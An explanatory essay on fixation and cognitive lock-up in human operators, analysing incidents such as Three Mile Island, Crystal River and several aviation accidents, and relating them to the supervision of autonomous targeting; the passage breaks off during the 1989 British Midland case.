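# Fixation errors and cognitive lock-up: from control rooms, operating theatres and cockpits to the supervision of autonomous targeting

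## What fixation and cognitive lock-up are

Fixation is a failure to revise a judgement or a course of action as a situation develops, despite opportunities to do so. Cognitive lock-up is the tendency to keep working on one fault or task and neglect others, which may be more urgent. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have described both among reactor operators, anaesthetists and airline pilots. Interest grew after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In 1990, Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described the typical forms of fixation.

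### Faults in a running process

Both failures occur during dynamic fault management, which means diagnosing a fault while keeping the affected process within safe limits, as the fault and the process keep changing. Unlike a mechanic with a broken engine on the bench, the operator of a running process cannot take as long as the diagnosis needs. Suppose the temperature begins to climb inside a water-cooled chemical reactor. The operator does not know whether a pump is failing, a valve has stuck or a thermometer has drifted. The reaction keeps producing heat, so she opens a reserve cooling line before she knows the cause, and the temperature falls. This gains her time but also alters the evidence, because the temperature reading now reflects both the fault and her remedy.

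Treating the symptom first is often good practice. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) describe a heart-surgery patient whose blood pressure fell because a large dose of sodium nitroprusside, a drug that lowers it, was running in by mistake. The team could not find the cause, but the patient needed a safe blood pressure sooner than a correct explanation. They gave drugs to raise the pressure, and these happened to be ideal against the overdose. The team turned their attention to the bags already on the infusion stand only when someone went to hang another.

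During such an episode, an operator has a situation assessment in mind, a current account of what is happening and why. It is based on partial evidence and guides action before anyone can confirm it, so the operator has to be ready to revise it.

### Two failures that often share a name

The reactor operator first blames the pump, a reasonable guess because it gave trouble last month. She starts the standby pump, but the flow of water stays low. The low flow is an opportunity to revise, meaning a cue available to her that could start a correction if she notices it and interprets it correctly. If she keeps working on the pumps, she is fixated. Woods and colleagues stress that the early assessment in a fixation usually fits the information available at the time, and that the failure is keeping it as the evidence changes. Applying the definition to a real accident requires further criteria,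 because hindsight makes cues look more obvious than they were.

Now suppose that she finds the stuck valve at once and sets about freeing it, while a feed tank nearby fills towards overflow. Her diagnosis of the valve is correct, but she keeps working on it when she should turn to the tank. This is cognitive lock-up. *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, 2010) follows Moray and Rotenberg in defining it as the tendency of operators to deal with disturbances one after another. The paper's main example is Eastern Air Lines flight 401. In 1972 its crew broke off a landing because of a landing-gear warning, switched on the autopilot and worked on the problem. They missed the signs that the aircraft was losing height, and it crashed.

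The two failures can occur together. The crew of flight 401 failed to turn their attention away from the landing gear. They presumably also believed that the autopilot was holding their altitude, and if so, they failed to revise that belief.

Much of the literature does not separate them. Woods and colleagues use "cognitive lockup" as another name for fixation. In anaesthesia, *No simple fix for fixation errors* (Fioratou, Flin and Glavin, 2010) defines a fixation error as concentrating on a single aspect of a case to the detriment of more relevant ones, which would cover both the operator with the wrong diagnosis and the operator with the overflowing tank. *Momentary lapse of control*, by Dehais, Hodgetts and colleagues, instead uses "perseveration", a neuropsychologists' word for patients carrying on with an action after it has lost its point. The paper applies the word to the neglect of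 a second problem, as on United Air Lines flight 173, whose pilots circled near Portland in 1978 while dealing with a faulty landing-gear indicator and lost track of their fuel. It also applies the word to persistence with a failing solution to a single problem, as when a surgical team spent 35 minutes trying to pass a breathing tube into a patient who needed an opening in the windpipe.

The distinction matters to anyone designing a supervisory post. A colleague may free a fixated operator by suggesting another diagnosis, but that doesn't help an operator who has the right diagnosis and needs somebody to take over the second fault or pull her away from the first.

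### What an observer would see

Woods and colleagues summarise three patterns of behaviour that De Keyser and Woods described in fixated operators. The reactor illustrates each of them.

In "everything but that", the operator considers many hypotheses but never the correct one. She might switch pumps, recalibrate the thermometer, send someone to inspect the heat exchanger and then return to the pumps, all without asking about the valve. Because this looks incoherent, an observer who expects a fixated person to be stubborn could easily miss the fixation. It can resemble diagnostic vagabonding, in which a person jumps between diagnoses without testing any of them enough to confirm or reject it. Unlike an operator in "everything but that", a vagabonding operator may consider the correct diagnosis before moving on.

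"This and nothing else" is much easier to spot. The operator restarts the same pump for the fourth time and rereads the same pressure gauge. People in this state often notice the lack of results, so she may say that nothing is working, but she does not change her approach. The surgical team's repeated attempts with the breathing tube fit this pattern.

An observer would see very little sign of an "everything is O.K." fixation. The temperature rises, a second instrument shows the same rise, and the operator records both readings and carries on. If a colleague asks, she explains the readings away by saying that the thermometer has drifted in the past and the other instrument is due for service. This pattern would be especially hard to detect in a post where a machine does most of the acting, because a supervisor who is content sits still whether or not she is right to be.

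### Proposed causes

Woods and colleagues propose four processes that may cause fixation. More than one may operate in the same incident.

One explanation for fixation is poor scheduling of attention. People can examine only a few things at a time, so they have to keep shifting their attention to learn how the situation is changing. If they shift too late or skip part of the process, they miss the contrary evidence. Dehais and colleagues distinguish operators who do not notice a change from those who notice it but cannot shift to another plan.

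Another is inert knowledge, which a person has but does not call to mind when it is needed. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, describe a possible case. An elderly patient with signs of heart failure needed emergency surgery for a blood clot in the arm. Patients with heart failure often have too much fluid in their circulation, and the anaesthetist appears to have assumed that this one did. In fact, the patient had lost a lot of fluid because of high blood sugar and an earlier diuretic. When the anaesthetist gave another drug for high blood pressure, the systolic pressure dropped from about 200 to 90 within ten minutes. Colleagues who reviewed the case thought the circumstances should have prompted questions about fluid volume. We cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the anaesthetist lacked the relevant knowledge or had it and did not use it.

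An operator may also fail to think of other explanations. She can doubt that the pump is the cause and still have no other candidate, and people tend to keep a doubtful explanation when they have no alternative.

The remaining process is a preference for a single explanation. One fault that accounts for every symptom is usually more likely than two unrelated faults at once, so the preference generally serves operators well. It misleads them when two faults do occur together, because they use their diagnosis of the first to explain symptoms caused by the second.

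For lock-up, Mioch and colleagues propose a more exact mechanism, which they built into a computer model of a pilot. Every goal in the model has a priority, and the priority of a neglected goal grows with time. Leaving the current goal carries a switching cost, so the simulated pilot changes tasks only when

priority of the other goal > priority of the current goal + switching cost.

The switching cost depends partly on time pressure, which the model computes as the time the tasks require divided by the time available. A task that needs 25 seconds and has 100 seconds available gives a value of 0.25. The switching cost rises when the value exceeds 0.75. In an invented example, the current fault has priority 5 and a new fault has priority 7. With a switching cost of 1, the simulated pilot switches to the new fault, because 7 exceeds the threshold of 6. If time pressure raises the switching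 cost to 3, the threshold becomes 8 and he stays with the current fault. He is therefore slowest to leave a task when he has the least time. The rule is a hypothesis precise enough to test, but it does not measure how real pilots behave.

Dehais and colleagues argue that stress, fatigue and workload that is too high or too low can reduce activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps people change plans. A healthy operator would then temporarily behave somewhat like a patient with an injury to that region. In one study they cite, pilots who made more errors on a card-sorting test with unannounced rule changes were also more likely to continue a simulated landing in bad weather. This correlation fits the theory but does not establish it, and Dehais and colleagues call for more studies of operators in safety-critical work. Their point about low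 workload is relevant to any job that consists mainly of watching.

### How fixation relates to better-known biases

Anchoring is the pull of a first estimate on later ones. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and trust evidence for what one already believes. In medicine, premature closure means that a doctor stops considering other diagnoses after finding one that seems to fit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. All of these can affect a single quick judgement, but fixation takes longer because a wrong assessment has to persist through later chances to correct it.

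The biases can contribute to fixation at different points. Anchoring on an early cue, or trusting a machine's classification, may lead a person to the wrong assessment. Premature closure then ends the search for alternatives, and confirmation bias leads the person to discount evidence against the assessment. But a person may show any of these biases and still recover at the next reading. In the randomised trial *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, medical officers received differently framed handovers before a simulated anaesthetic emergency. The framing could have misled them, but it made no difference to how long they took to reach the correct diagnosis. The result shows that a biased start need not end in fixation, but one null result in a simulator does not establish that misleading handovers are harmless.

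Woods and colleagues are sceptical of explaining accidents by bias. They question how much the errors college students make on artificial tasks can explain a disaster. They think fixation arises when people apply reasoning that usually works to a problem it does not suit, such as one whose early cues point strongly to a plausible wrong answer. If they are right, someone assessing a supervisory post will learn more by studying the situations it presents than by testing the people who hold it for bias.

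### Why revising is hard even for a good operator

Some discrepant signals are false alarms that a competent operator has to discount, which advice to "stay open to new evidence" overlooks. Suppose a display produces twenty discrepant signals an hour, nineteen of them spurious, and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take forty minutes of every hour, but an operator who ignored them all would miss the one that mattered. In the moment, sensible discounting may look exactly like the "everything is O.K." pattern.

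Besides taking time, checking can keep an operator from assembling the readings into a coherent picture if her attention jumps to every new signal. Without that picture, she cannot tell which signals are discrepant. But if her attention never moves, she will miss the cues that should change the picture. Woods and colleagues described this as a conflict between revising an assessment and keeping it coherent, and wrote in 1994 that how practitioners manage it was "largely unstudied".

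Woods and colleagues describe a cockpit simulator study by Fischer, Orasanu and Montalvo in which crews faced several connected problems at once. The better crews saw how the problems affected one another and prepared for what would come next, while the weaker ones traded one problem for another. Each problem had a written procedure, so the difficulty lay in managing them together. False alarms add to that difficulty. Carim, Saurin and Dekker argue in *How the cockpit manages anomalies* that a false alarm can set off a cascade of further disturbances, which pilots handle with rules of thumb, analogies and experience.

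Military command requires the same. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) called it of utmost importance that operators of command and control systems keep their understanding up to date from moment to moment in a crisis. In supervisory control, a machine acts and a person monitors, approves, corrects or stops it. The report described the workload of this kind of control as swinging between boredom and extreme demand.

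### What a supervisor of autonomous targeting does

Autonomous targeting is machine selection of targets, with or without machine engagement, under some form of human supervision. The supervisor may approve an attack, monitor it, veto it before it begins or abort it once it is under way. With a human "in the loop", the machine proposes a target and nothing happens until a person approves the attack. Anduril, an American arms company, reportedly runs its Altius drones this way although they could complete a mission alone, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). With a human "on the loop", the machine selects and engages targets without further input, while a person monitors it and can override it. The Pentagon's term for this is "operator-supervised", in the 2023 directive quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance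 for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) points out. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so the official categories may change. The label alone does not establish how much control the operator has, which depends on whether the operator can intervene before the weapon strikes, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes. Even a careful approval can go out of date. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a drone swarm is launched against a tank formation that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original decision still covers them.

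## Deciding whether an incident was a fixation: Three Mile Island

After an accident, almost any wrong diagnosis can look like a fixation. An investigator therefore asks whether the first assessment was reasonable at the time, whether the operators persisted in it and whether they had opportunities to revise it.

If the first assessment made no sense even at the start, the error was a misdiagnosis rather than a fixation. If the crew dropped it at the next reading, they revised it as good diagnosticians routinely do. If no available cue pointed to the true fault, the problem lay in the instruments. Woods and colleagues also use the test of opportunities for correction to separate fixation from inexperience and missing knowledge, because an operator cannot correct an assessment using a cue she never learned to interpret. At Three Mile Island, the hardest question to settle is whether the operators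 were fixated or lacked the experience or knowledge to interpret the cues.

### What hindsight does to the evidence

The test of opportunities is hard to apply fairly because investigators must decide which cues should have alerted the operators when they already know what every cue meant. This invites hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. Woods and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which participants read about an event and estimated how likely its possible outcomes had been. Those who had learned the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even though they were told to ignore it. People also overestimate what others knew beforehand and misremember their own predictions.

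Knowing the outcome affects judgements of quality too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked anaesthetists to rate descriptions of identical care that differed only in the patient's outcome. The anaesthetists rated the care substandard when the outcome was bad and acceptable when it was neutral. Lipshitz found the same tendency among middle-rank military officers who judged the decisions of a hypothetical officer.

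Being on guard against the bias does not seem to help. In the studies that Woods and colleagues review, telling people to ignore the outcome did not work, and neither did explaining the bias. People did better when they had to explain how each of several outcomes might have come about, or to list reasons for and against each. Another of the studies found a stronger bias when the outcome came with a causal explanation than when it was due to chance. That should worry anyone who works from accident reports, since a good one explains how one event led to the next.

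A cue-by-cue timeline helps an investigator consider alternative explanations. For each cue, the investigator records when it appeared, whether the operators could see it from where they were working, how they interpreted it and what it actually meant. He then works through the list in order, with the later entries covered, and asks what else could have produced each reading. A single high thermometer reading has many innocent explanations, but far fewer remain if the thermometer still reads high long after the supposed cause has gone. A cue counts as an opportunity to revise the diagnosis only if the operators saw it or should have looked, and if the innocent explanation had by then become hard to defend. The method reduces hindsight bias but cannot remove it, because whoever chooses the entries knows how the accident ended.

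### How a leak came to look like too much water

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurised-water reactor. Water circulated through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling, and carried the heat to steam generators. There, a separate supply of water boiled, and the steam drove the turbine.

The pressurizer is a tank connected to the reactor's water circuit, holding water with a cushion of steam on top. Steam compresses easily and water hardly at all, so the cushion absorbs changes in pressure. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve at the top opens and lets steam and water out through a discharge line to a drain tank. If the relief valve sticks open, the operators can stop the flow by closing a second valve, the block valve.

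When water fills the whole pressurizer, the cushion disappears and operators say that the system has "gone solid". They then have much less control over the pressure, and a surge could damage the system. The crew at Three Mile Island had learned to put avoiding this above almost everything else. According to *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective* (ATHEANA is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for finding conditions that lead operators into unsafe acts), a set of case studies by the commission, the operators had come from the Navy's nuclear programme, where going solid is a major concern. Their training at the plant had not changed that view.

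Just after 04:00 on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, and the reactor shut down seconds later, although the radioactive material in the core kept producing heat. The pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as designed. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident but stuck open. Backup feedwater pumps had started, but closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators.

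About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, an emergency system that replaces water lost from the reactor. Two large pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. But the water level in the pressurizer was already rising. At first this was because the pumps were adding water faster than the valve was losing it, and the water was expanding as it heated. After about five and a half minutes, the pressure was low enough that water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer.

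In most leaks the pressurizer level falls. At Three Mile Island the water was escaping from the top of the pressurizer, so the gauge showed a high level while the reactor was losing water. Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, concluded that the system was about to go solid. About four and a half minutes into the accident, he shut down one injection pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Over the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of what the system held.

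### What the crew saw and how they read it

Most of the times in the table come from the NRC's log, which follows an industry reconstruction made in 1979. The rest come from testimony and plant records.

| Time | Cue | How the crew read it | What it meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00 | A panel light shows that the relief valve's power is off | The valve has shut | The valve had the command to shut but was still open |
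| 04:02–04:05 | Pressurizer level reaches 363 inches and keeps rising while pressure falls | There is too much water, and the system may go solid | Water was escaping from the top of the pressurizer |
| 04:11 | An alarm signals high water in the sump of the containment building | They did not recognise a leak | Coolant was spilling from the drain tank |
| 04:14–04:20 | A safety disc on the drain tank bursts and the tank's pressure drops | They noted the drop but did not infer a leak | The open valve had overfilled the tank |
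| 04:20–04:40 | The neutron count rises, and a boron measurement is low | They did not understand the significance | Steam was displacing water in the core |
| From 04:25 | The discharge line is hot, reaching 285°F on the plant's records | The valve has a known leak, and the pipe is still hot from its brief opening | Coolant was still flowing through the valve |
| 04:38 | Sump pumps are running, with more than six feet of water in the sump | The water is of unknown origin and may be radioactive, so they stop the pumps | Coolant was collecting on the containment floor |
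| 05:00 | The containment building is at 170°F, with raised pressure | They apparently did not notice these readings, though they turned on the building's fans and coolers | Steam was escaping into the building |
| 05:14 and 05:41 | The reactor coolant pumps vibrate severely | The pumps may break, so they shut them down two at a time | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |
| 06:18 | The discharge line is still hot | They close the block valve four minutes later | The relief valve had been open for more than two hours |
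| No time in the log | Thermocouples, which measure temperature at the core's outlet, read very high | The thermocouples are faulty | The core was overheating |

The thermocouple readings probably came late, since the core did not begin to become uncovered until around 06:00. They can help explain why the crew was slow to restore injection, but they probably did not give the crew an early chance to discover that the valve was open.

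The table makes the diagnosis look easier than it was, because it includes the cues that pointed to the leak and leaves out nearly all the others. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and Craig Faust, the other control room operator, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave them no useful information. The NRC also found that many instruments that could have helped were on back panels, out of sight of the crew's normal working positions. Woods and colleagues call it a myth that people should grasp the significance of any data physically available to them. When a hundred alarms are sounding, finding the few that matter is a large part of the operators' work.

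### Who had the block valve closed

Witnesses gave conflicting accounts of who prompted the crew to close the block valve. Leland Rogers, the site representative of the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, said he asked about the valve during a conference call shortly after 06:00. Rogers said that George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, did not know whether it was shut, sent someone to find out and soon heard that it was. Frederick said in one account that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the valve, and in another that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

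The NRC credits outsiders with eventually identifying the right response. That fits Rogers or the incoming supervisor, though it does not decide between them. The log also has the operators asking for the discharge line temperature at 06:18, four minutes before the valve closed, which suggests that somebody suspected the relief valve and was not just trying things. (The NRC's summary puts the closing itself at 06:18, apparently because it merges the request with the action.)

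If Frederick's second explanation is right, the crew changed what they were doing without revising their diagnosis. This is consistent with their taking almost another hour to restore injection. Operators who had realised that the reactor had been losing water for two hours would presumably have started refilling it at once.

The NRC's summary gives an even longer delay, with no attempt to restore injection until 08:17, but its own log records a first attempt at 07:20, when the operators started injection by hand. It ran for only about 18 minutes. The entry for 08:17 to 08:27 describes a later interruption and restart, in which pumps tripped and the operators started pumps by hand. As much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water by 06:48, before the first attempt.

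### Whether it was a fixation

The crew's first assessment was reasonable. At 04:05 a light suggested that the valve was closed, and the pressurizer level was high and rising towards the written limit of 400 inches. The falling pressure did not fit that assessment, but the emergency had begun less than five minutes earlier.

The operators also clearly persisted in their wrong assessment. They kept injection low and even drained water from the system, and they left the relief valve's line open until 06:22. If the delay in restoring injection means they still believed the system was full, the wrong assessment lasted until at least 07:20.

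The panel light and the pressurizer level were not opportunities to correct the wrong diagnosis, because both supported it. The falling pressure was a warning, and it was noticed. Kunder, who arrived at about 04:45, later testified that he had never seen the level so high with the pressure so low. But nobody had trained the operators for a leak through the top of the pressurizer, which makes the level rise instead of fall. The pump vibration and the neutron count would have helped only someone who realised that the water in the reactor was boiling. For these three cues, missing knowledge explains the crew's failure at least as well as fixation does.

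It does not explain the hot discharge line so easily. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another required the crew to close the block valve when the line reached 130°F. The crew had a reason to discount the reading, because the line normally ran hot from a small leak. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had found readings of about 198°F in old logs and remembered some just over 200°F. He recalled the line being somewhere in the 230s during the accident. He thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's opening and expected the pipe to take a while to cool.

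According to the NRC's log, the crew twice attributed the pipe's temperature to leftover heat. That explanation was sensible at 04:25, but it implied that the pipe would cool, and nearly two hours later it was still hot. The crew knew enough to suspect the valve, and the persistent heat had undermined their reason for not suspecting it.

The water in the sump is nearly as strong a case. Frederick took the call about it and confirmed the figure on the control room computer, but he did not know where the water was coming from. He recommended stopping the pumps so that they would not carry radioactive water out of the building. That was a sensible precaution, but more than six feet of unexplained water was also a reason to look for a leak.

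These two cues are enough to call the accident a fixation, and Woods and colleagues name it as an example. It is not a pure example, despite its fame, because even a crew that had dealt with the discharge line correctly would have lacked the training to understand much of what else they were seeing.

### An error by the crew, or the result of their training

To call the episode a fixation is to describe what the operators did. It leaves open how far they were to blame.

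The case against the crew is that they cut back high-pressure injection without working out why the pressure was falling. The injection had started automatically, and if they had left it running, the accident would have been minor. The NRC classes the cutback as an unsafe action, specifically a mistake, and as a substantial cause of the core damage. The crew also disregarded a temperature that, under two of their own procedures, was grounds for suspicion or action.

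In the crew's defence, they did much of what their training, instruments and procedures had prepared them to do. They had learned to fear a solid system, and they acted before the level reached the written limit. Their procedures for leaks gave no direct guidance on a leak through the relief valve. The panel light for that valve was worse than no light, because it showed whether the valve was powered to open, not whether it was open. The same crew quickly corrected another problem once they had an accurate indicator. Eight minutes into the accident, Faust scanned the lights for the backup feedwater valves, saw that two were closed and opened them. He might have done so sooner if a maintenance tag had not covered one of the lights.

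A useful check is whether other operators made the same mistake. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that operators at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, had done so in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with high-pressure injection, apparently because of the rising level. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but the Commission concluded that they had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events.

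Operators at Davis-Besse had already made the same mistake, so it is hard to blame it on the personal failings of the Three Mile Island crew. But the Davis-Besse operators shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, while at Three Mile Island it took two hours and 22 minutes. Shared training and design therefore explain the wrong first response better than they explain how long it lasted. The comparison is imperfect because the crews did not face equally demanding emergencies. Davis-Besse was running at 9 per cent of full power and Three Mile Island at 97 per cent.

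Written procedures cannot settle the matter either. The operators at Three Mile Island obeyed the limit on pressurizer level and disregarded the limits on the discharge line, so by that standard they were both right and wrong. Woods and colleagues describe a cockpit simulator study designed so that crews who followed standard fuel procedures would lose an engine. One flight engineer learned that a fuel gauge was out of service, departed from the standard procedure in case of further trouble, and kept the engine running. Counting every departure from procedure as an error would mean counting this precaution as one.

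The evidence favours the crew's defenders on the decision to cut injection. It supports them less on the discharge line warning, though the plant had made that warning easy to ignore by running for so long with a leaking valve. Whether the crew was at fault affects what an organisation does next. Replacing or disciplining the operators should help if they were the problem, but if the next crew would have made the same mistake, the organisation has to change what that crew will see and learn. After Three Mile Island, the industry and the regulator revised control room design, emergency procedures and training.

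### A shorter case at Crystal River

A similar indication misled operators at Crystal River 3 in Florida, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, on 8 December 1991. The plant was starting up when a spray valve stuck partly open, though the panel lights showed it as closed. This valve lowers the pressure by spraying cooler water into the pressurizer's steam cushion. In the NRC's log, the incident begins at 02:49.

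As the pressure fell, the operators assumed that the reactor's water was cooling and shrinking, so they raised the power several times to warm it. Reports of steam flowing to a tank elsewhere in the plant seemed to support this explanation. They shut off that flow, but the pressure kept falling. The water temperature was dropping only slightly and the pressurizer level was fairly steady, neither of which fit the explanation. They also considered the spray valve, and at about 02:53 they used the manual control to make sure it was closed, but the valve did not move and the lights did not change.

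The reactor shut down automatically at 03:09. Two minutes later an operator bypassed the automatic emergency injection, so injection started only after a supervisor had the bypass removed at 03:19. The crew soon cut off the flow because they feared overfilling the pressurizer. At 03:53, about an hour after the trouble began, a supervisor suggested closing another valve in the spray line. The pressure began to rise rapidly within a minute. The spray line returns water to the same circuit, so the stuck valve had lowered the pressure without any loss of coolant.

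Crystal River passes the test of opportunities more easily than Three Mile Island. A briefing at the start of the shift had warned the crew of trouble with the spray valve's position indicator, the light they relied on. The crew's first assessment is weaker, since the NRC describes it as a snap judgement that the whole crew adopted without question.

The NRC also credits experienced plant managers in the control room with the two interventions that helped most, removing the bypass and closing the second valve. However, experience and a late arrival were not enough to stop the water loss quickly. Kunder came in at about 04:45 and saw that the readings were strange, but the relief valve went on losing water for more than an hour and a half.

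## Finding the conditions that mislead: garden paths and masked symptoms

Misleading indications helped to trap the crews at Three Mile Island and Crystal River, and could have trapped other crews too. Anyone assessing a supervisory post therefore needs a way to find such conditions before they cause an accident. In a garden-path scenario, early cues point strongly to a plausible wrong answer, and later, usually weaker, cues point to the right one. A symptom of the true fault is masked when something else hides it, cancels it or explains it away. When a scenario has both, the operator starts with the wrong answer and then sees less of the evidence against it.

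### How doctors went down the garden path

In *LCS*, Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues at the University of Minnesota used garden paths to study how doctors diagnose heart disease in children. They gave four cases to 12 people: four medical students who had just finished a six-week course in the subject, four trainees who had each looked after about 150 such patients, and four experts, two of whom had practised for more than 20 years. Each person read a patient's file aloud in a fixed order, said what they were thinking and gave a diagnosis at the end. They could look back through the file but not ahead.

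The files came from real patients. In one case, the child had an obstruction just below the aortic valve. An obstruction at the valve itself is more common, and the file contained strong signs of it, including a murmur and a vibration that a doctor could feel on the chest. But a narrowed valve normally clicks as it opens, and the examining doctor had heard no click, which was strong evidence against that diagnosis. Eight of the 12 participants still diagnosed the more common disease: all four students, two of the trainees and the two less experienced experts.

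Six of these eight never considered the correct diagnosis. In interviews afterwards, all six knew of the disease and could describe it. This is a much clearer case of inert knowledge than that of the anaesthetist who misjudged the elderly patient's fluids, because here the researchers checked that the six had the knowledge.

Two of the eight counted the missing click as support for the common disease, which was a factual error, and two did not relate it to that disease at all. The other four recognised it as evidence against their diagnosis but kept the diagnosis. Two of these four, a student and a trainee, stopped worrying about the click once an x-ray showed an enlarged aorta. They apparently believed that the enlarged aorta produces the click, so they no longer needed the click after seeing the aorta. In fact, the narrow valve causes both, but their introductory textbook stated or strongly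 implied the same mistake. The student also suggested that the missing click might just reflect the judgement of whoever had examined the child.

A second case produced the same number of wrong answers but less fixation. The child's heart sounds were typical of a common defect, a hole between the two upper chambers of the heart, but the child actually had a rarer condition in which all the veins from the lungs connect to the wrong side of the heart. The child's skin was slightly blue, which fitted the rare condition and counted against the hole. A later x-ray showed a classic sign of a third condition, in which only some of the veins are misconnected. Eight people were wrong again, but only one of them settled on the hole alone. Four chose the third condition, and three of those had apparently switched to it because of the x-ray, so they were wrong despite revising their diagnosis. Counting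 only the wrong final answers in such a test mixes fixation with other errors, so it is better to record each change of diagnosis along the way.

All 12 people correctly diagnosed the one case that Feltovich and colleagues had chosen because nothing in it contradicted the obvious answer.

### Whether to blame the problem or the person

In *Strolling Down the Garden Path*, Johnson and Thompson (1981) wrote of "error prone tasks" in expert problem solving, a phrase that places the source of the error in the task. The argument for this view is that nobody can compare every finding with every fault they know about, and it is much quicker to work on the few likely explanations that a distinctive symptom suggests. This usually succeeds because most distinctive symptoms have their usual causes. But two quite different faults sometimes produce the same symptom, which then leads the person to draw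 on the wrong part of their knowledge.

Six people could describe the disease they had failed to consider, which fits this argument well. But Feltovich and colleagues also attributed some of the errors to weaknesses in people's knowledge. Their less experienced subjects had weaker links in memory between related diseases and a vaguer idea of which findings are consistent with each disease. In the second case, for example, one trainee thought of the correct diagnosis but rejected it because she wrongly believed that a child of five was too old to have the disease.

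The two most experienced doctors solved both cases, but in different ways. One considered the related diseases together as soon as a strong cue appeared. The other committed himself to the common valve disease "until proved otherwise", then turned to the two rarer forms as soon as he read that there was no click. He had taken much the same shortcut as the people who failed, so the shortcut alone cannot explain their errors. It seems to be safe only for someone who knows which finding should make him abandon the first diagnosis. If so, operators need to learn what would rule out each common fault as well as what the rare faults look like.

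The study is weak evidence of how long operators stay fixated. It had only 12 subjects and used written cases, so the patients didn't get worse while the doctors thought, and the doctors didn't have to choose a treatment. But it does show that a well-chosen case can lead competent people to a wrong answer even without time pressure.

### Ways to mask a symptom

It helps to sort masking by what does the hiding, because each kind calls for a different check.

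Operators can mistake a new symptom for the effect of a known defect, as they did at Three Mile Island when they attributed the hot discharge line to a relief valve that was already leaking. Suppose that a temperature sensor on a bearing has read 5 degrees too high for months, and the operators have learned to subtract 5. One day it reads 15 degrees above normal. The defect accounts for only 5 of those degrees, but the operators may attribute all 15 to it. An assessor can look for masking in the list of overdue repairs, since any defect the staff are used to could hide a real symptom. If a repair has to wait, the operators should at least know how large an error the defect can cause.

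An indicator can show the command sent to a device rather than the device's actual state, as the relief valve's panel light did at Three Mile Island. To find such indicators, an assessor has to trace each signal to its source. If the "valve closed" light takes its signal from the switch, the operator needs another sign that changes only when the valve itself moves, such as flow in the pipe beyond it.

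One fault can remove the symptom of another. Suppose a tank is leaking while a stuck inlet valve lets in extra water at the same rate. The level stays steady, so a low-level alarm never sounds. The flow meters would still reveal the leak, because they would show more water entering than leaving through the outlet pipe. An assessor can look for such cases by taking faults in pairs and checking which readings they push in opposite directions. There are too many pairs to test them all, but an assessor can test those that affect the few readings operators rely on most.

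### Automation that hides a fault until it can't

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. If a fault pushes down a variable that the controller is holding steady, the controller pushes it back up, and the reading looks normal. The trend becomes visible only when the controller can't compensate any further, and by then the process may be out of control.

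This happened to a China Airlines Boeing 747SP on 19 February 1985. It was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific, from Taipei to Los Angeles, when its right outer engine lost power. The uneven thrust tended to turn and roll it to the right. The autopilot resisted with the control surfaces on the wings but did not operate the rudder, and neither did the captain. The wings stayed nearly level for a time while the autopilot used up its available control. Meanwhile, the crew worked on the engine and the captain watched the airspeed fall. When he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered it. Two people were seriously injured.

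The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The crew knew that an engine had lost power, so their error was closer to cognitive lock-up than to fixation on a wrong diagnosis. They attended to the engine and the airspeed while a more urgent problem grew. Masking can encourage lock-up as well as fixation, because an operator has little reason to leave one problem for another that he cannot see.

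The autopilot's compensation was visible in the cockpit because it had turned the control wheel well to the left. This suggests that assessors should generally check whether the operator can see how much the automation is compensating as well as the result. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor unusual movements of the variables they control. She also argued that they should fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully, though engineers often consider graceful degradation a virtue. Her advice has drawbacks, because compensation gives the operator time and, as she noted, too many flashing red lights confuse people. Displaying the automatic controller's remaining capacity might keep the benefit of compensation without adding an alarm for every small correction.

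The handover is difficult even if the operator notices the problem. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over when automation reaches its limit has no time to do this, and the process is then hardest to control.

### When the wrong action seems to work

An operator's own action can also remove a symptom, which is especially dangerous because it seems to confirm the diagnosis. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 climbing out of London for Belfast. The aircraft shook, and the pilots noticed smoke or a smell of burning. They decided the fault was in the right engine and throttled it back, and the shaking stopped.

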